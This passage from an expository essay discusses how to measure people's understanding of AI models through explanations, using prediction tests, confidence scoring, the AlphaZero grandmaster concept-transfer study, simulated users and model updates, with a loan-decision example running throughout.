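A prediction test can show that a user is wrong, but not what the user believes. Other methods can reveal those beliefs. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, drawing, sorting cards, and "teach-back", in which people explain the system to somebody else. They warn that these methods are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. During teach-back, the applicant might mention the minimum income within a minute. Someone else might predict the model's outputs well by remembering similar cases, yet be unable to state any rule. It therefore seems sensible to score users on their predictions and use teach-back to find out what went wrong.

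A stronger test also includes some questions that users can't answer from the explanation. For example, a user who has read only that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval can't tell whether income mattered more than missed payments. The right answer is "cannot tell", as in the large test of the Explanation Navigator. The test needs to mix these questions with answerable ones, so that a user can't do well by answering "cannot tell" every time.

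The delay before the test also matters. The Turkish students sat their exam in the same session as their practice, and Deep3's users answered questions straight after each task, so neither experiment measured what people remembered a week later. The right delay depends on the use. An officer who works with the model every day needs the knowledge tomorrow, while a refused applicant may need it in six months.

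It would be cleaner to test half the users immediately and the other half only after a delay than to test everyone twice, because taking the first test may help people remember. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite research which found that recalling information strengthens memory more than rereading it.

Finally, users should say how likely each of their predictions is to be right. Suppose a user's average confidence was 76% before the conversation, when 75% of their predictions were right. Afterwards, their average confidence is 92%, and 82.5% of their predictions are right. The user has learned something but is now overconfident, because their confidence rose by 16 points and their accuracy by only 7.5. Recording only accuracy would miss the overconfidence, and recording only confidence would exaggerate how much the user learned.

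People may not report their confidence honestly, especially if they want to look modest or clever. A researcher can make honesty pay by deducting money in proportion to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. For someone who really thinks they have a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is:

for saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

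for saying 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Exaggerating costs more, and so does false modesty.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this scheme. The researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it might well have found ideas that human players had missed.

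The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from ones it rejected, without knowing in advance which concepts they would find. Each pattern was an unnamed candidate concept, identified only by a set of positions in which it was especially strong.

Many candidate concepts would be useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then agreed more often with the full program in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on human games, and dropped concepts that could be explained equally well from the human games.

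The test of the grandmasters had three stages:

1. They solved positions that illustrated the concepts, without help.
2. They studied positions together with the moves AlphaZero preferred.
3. They solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict the model. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts lie at the frontier of human understanding, and call the result a proof of concept despite its small scale.

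That description seems right. All four players would improve one time in 16 even if the teaching did nothing and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse. The study also had no control group, so practice could explain some of the gain, as it did for two of the three extra right answers in the loan example. The last set of positions may have been a little easier for these players.

The grandmasters may instead have learned something more general than the concepts. Studying AlphaZero's moves might have made them more willing to consider odd-looking ones. Researchers could check this by also testing the players on positions that illustrate a concept they had not been taught. If they improved just as much on those, they had learned about AlphaZero's style. That is still knowledge of the target model, but it would not show that they had learned a particular concept.

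The experiment provides little evidence about conversation, because the grandmasters learned from examples and AlphaZero could not answer their questions or adapt to what they found difficult. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that discusses a concept with each player. It would have to teach better than examples alone to justify the extra effort.

### Every conversation is different

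In the chess experiment, the researchers could decide exactly what each player would see. Researchers can't do this with a conversational explainer, because what the user says helps determine the explanation. Kim and colleagues call the user "entangled" in the method for this reason. Even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project may want different explanations, and a language model can respond quite differently to two questions that differ by a few words.

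Randomly assigning people to the explainer or to a control group still measures the average effect of having the explainer available, but not the effect of any particular explanation, because each user may get a different one. If people who asked about missed payments scored highest, the answers may have helped them, or they may already have known what to ask.

Researchers can separate the effect of taking part in a conversation from the effect of its content by giving each user a partner who only reads the finished transcript. If both get 33 applications right, taking part added nothing to reading. If the user gets 33 and the reader gets 31, taking part may have helped, but the explanation may also have suited the reader less well because the explainer had fitted it to the user. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by pairing each user with a reader who has about the same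 knowledge.

Such experiments are slow and expensive, and a new version of the explainer may come out before the results are ready. Developers want to try hundreds of small changes, which they can't do if each test needs 288 people.

### Simulated users

Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models as simulated users during development. A simulated user talks with the explainer, predicts what the target model will do on new cases, and is scored on those predictions. They present this as a quick and cheap signal, and still want real people for the final evaluation.

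The simulated users that tested SNAPE-PM gave feedback at random and couldn't learn anything. A language model playing the user is more realistic because its answers depend on what the explainer told it. But it may learn from a different part of the explanation than a person would. It can use all of a 2,000-word message, while a tired applicant may stop after the first sentence. It also still remembers the start of the conversation a week later, unless the researcher deletes that part. And it may know things its character shouldn't, such as how credit scores usually work.

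Differences between simulated and real users matter most when developers use the scores to improve the explainer. If longer messages help simulated users but put off real ones, hundreds of rounds of improvement will produce an explainer that teaches language models well but writes messages too long for people. Minimizing randomness in the simulated user's responses makes a test easier to repeat, but doesn't make those responses more like a person's.

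A small check would be to test real and simulated users on the same few explainers. Suppose real users learn most from explainer A, less from B and least from C. If simulated users' scores rank the three in the same order, developers have some reason to trust simulated users on similar designs, even if their scores are much higher than real users' scores. If simulated users score highest with C, their results are worse than none, because they would lead developers to choose the explainer that teaches real users least.

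The chess researchers used an artificial learner more cautiously. They used a weaker version of AlphaZero to help choose which concepts to offer the grandmasters, but relied on the grandmasters for evidence that people could learn them. If the weaker version wrongly rejected a concept, the researchers lost only that concept, and testing the grandmasters could reveal any it had wrongly accepted.

### When there is no answer key

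All these tests require the researcher to know the right value of c. For a loan decision, the researcher only has to run the model to find it. Finding it is harder when the concept is something like what the model counts as a "good" reply, because that may change with the wording of the request.

The researcher can keep the wording the same and ask the model several times, but if its answers vary, that limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If the model approves a borderline application in six runs out of ten, even a person who understands it perfectly can predict a single run correctly only 60% of the time. It would be fairer to ask users how often the model will approve such an application and compare their estimates with the results of many runs.

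A company may not let outsiders query its model, or nobody may know how to turn the strategy a user wants to understand into a set of labelled cases. Kim and colleagues would then measure whether the user does better at a task that depends on the concept. For a chess player, this might be a rise in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

Task results are less direct evidence that a user has learned a concept than the user's predictions are. The player's rating may rise because the puzzles were good practice, even if the player didn't learn the concept they were meant to teach. A loan officer may make better decisions because the explainer prompted them to look at payment records, without learning anything about the model. That may be enough for an employer, but not for an auditor, who has to say how the model will treat new applicants.

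### When the target model changes

A test score describes a person's understanding of one version of a model. Companies often update their models, and the interface may look the same afterwards. Sanchez and colleagues point out that people's mental models also keep changing as they use a system, so a single test measures their understanding at only one moment.

Suppose the lender raises the penalty for a missed payment from 10 points to 15. Of the 40 test applications, the new model refuses 6 that the old one approved. The user who scored 33 had correctly predicted approval for five of those six. If the user makes the same predictions for the new model, those five are wrong and the sixth is right. The score falls to 33 − 5 + 1 = 29, even though the user has forgotten nothing and has no reason to feel less sure.

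The lender can detect this without testing anybody, by running the 40 applications through the new model and comparing the results with the user's old predictions. If no decisions have changed, the old score is still valid for those applications, although the model may now behave differently on others. If six have changed, the lender knows which applications to show its officers, and can then retest the officers on new applications like those.
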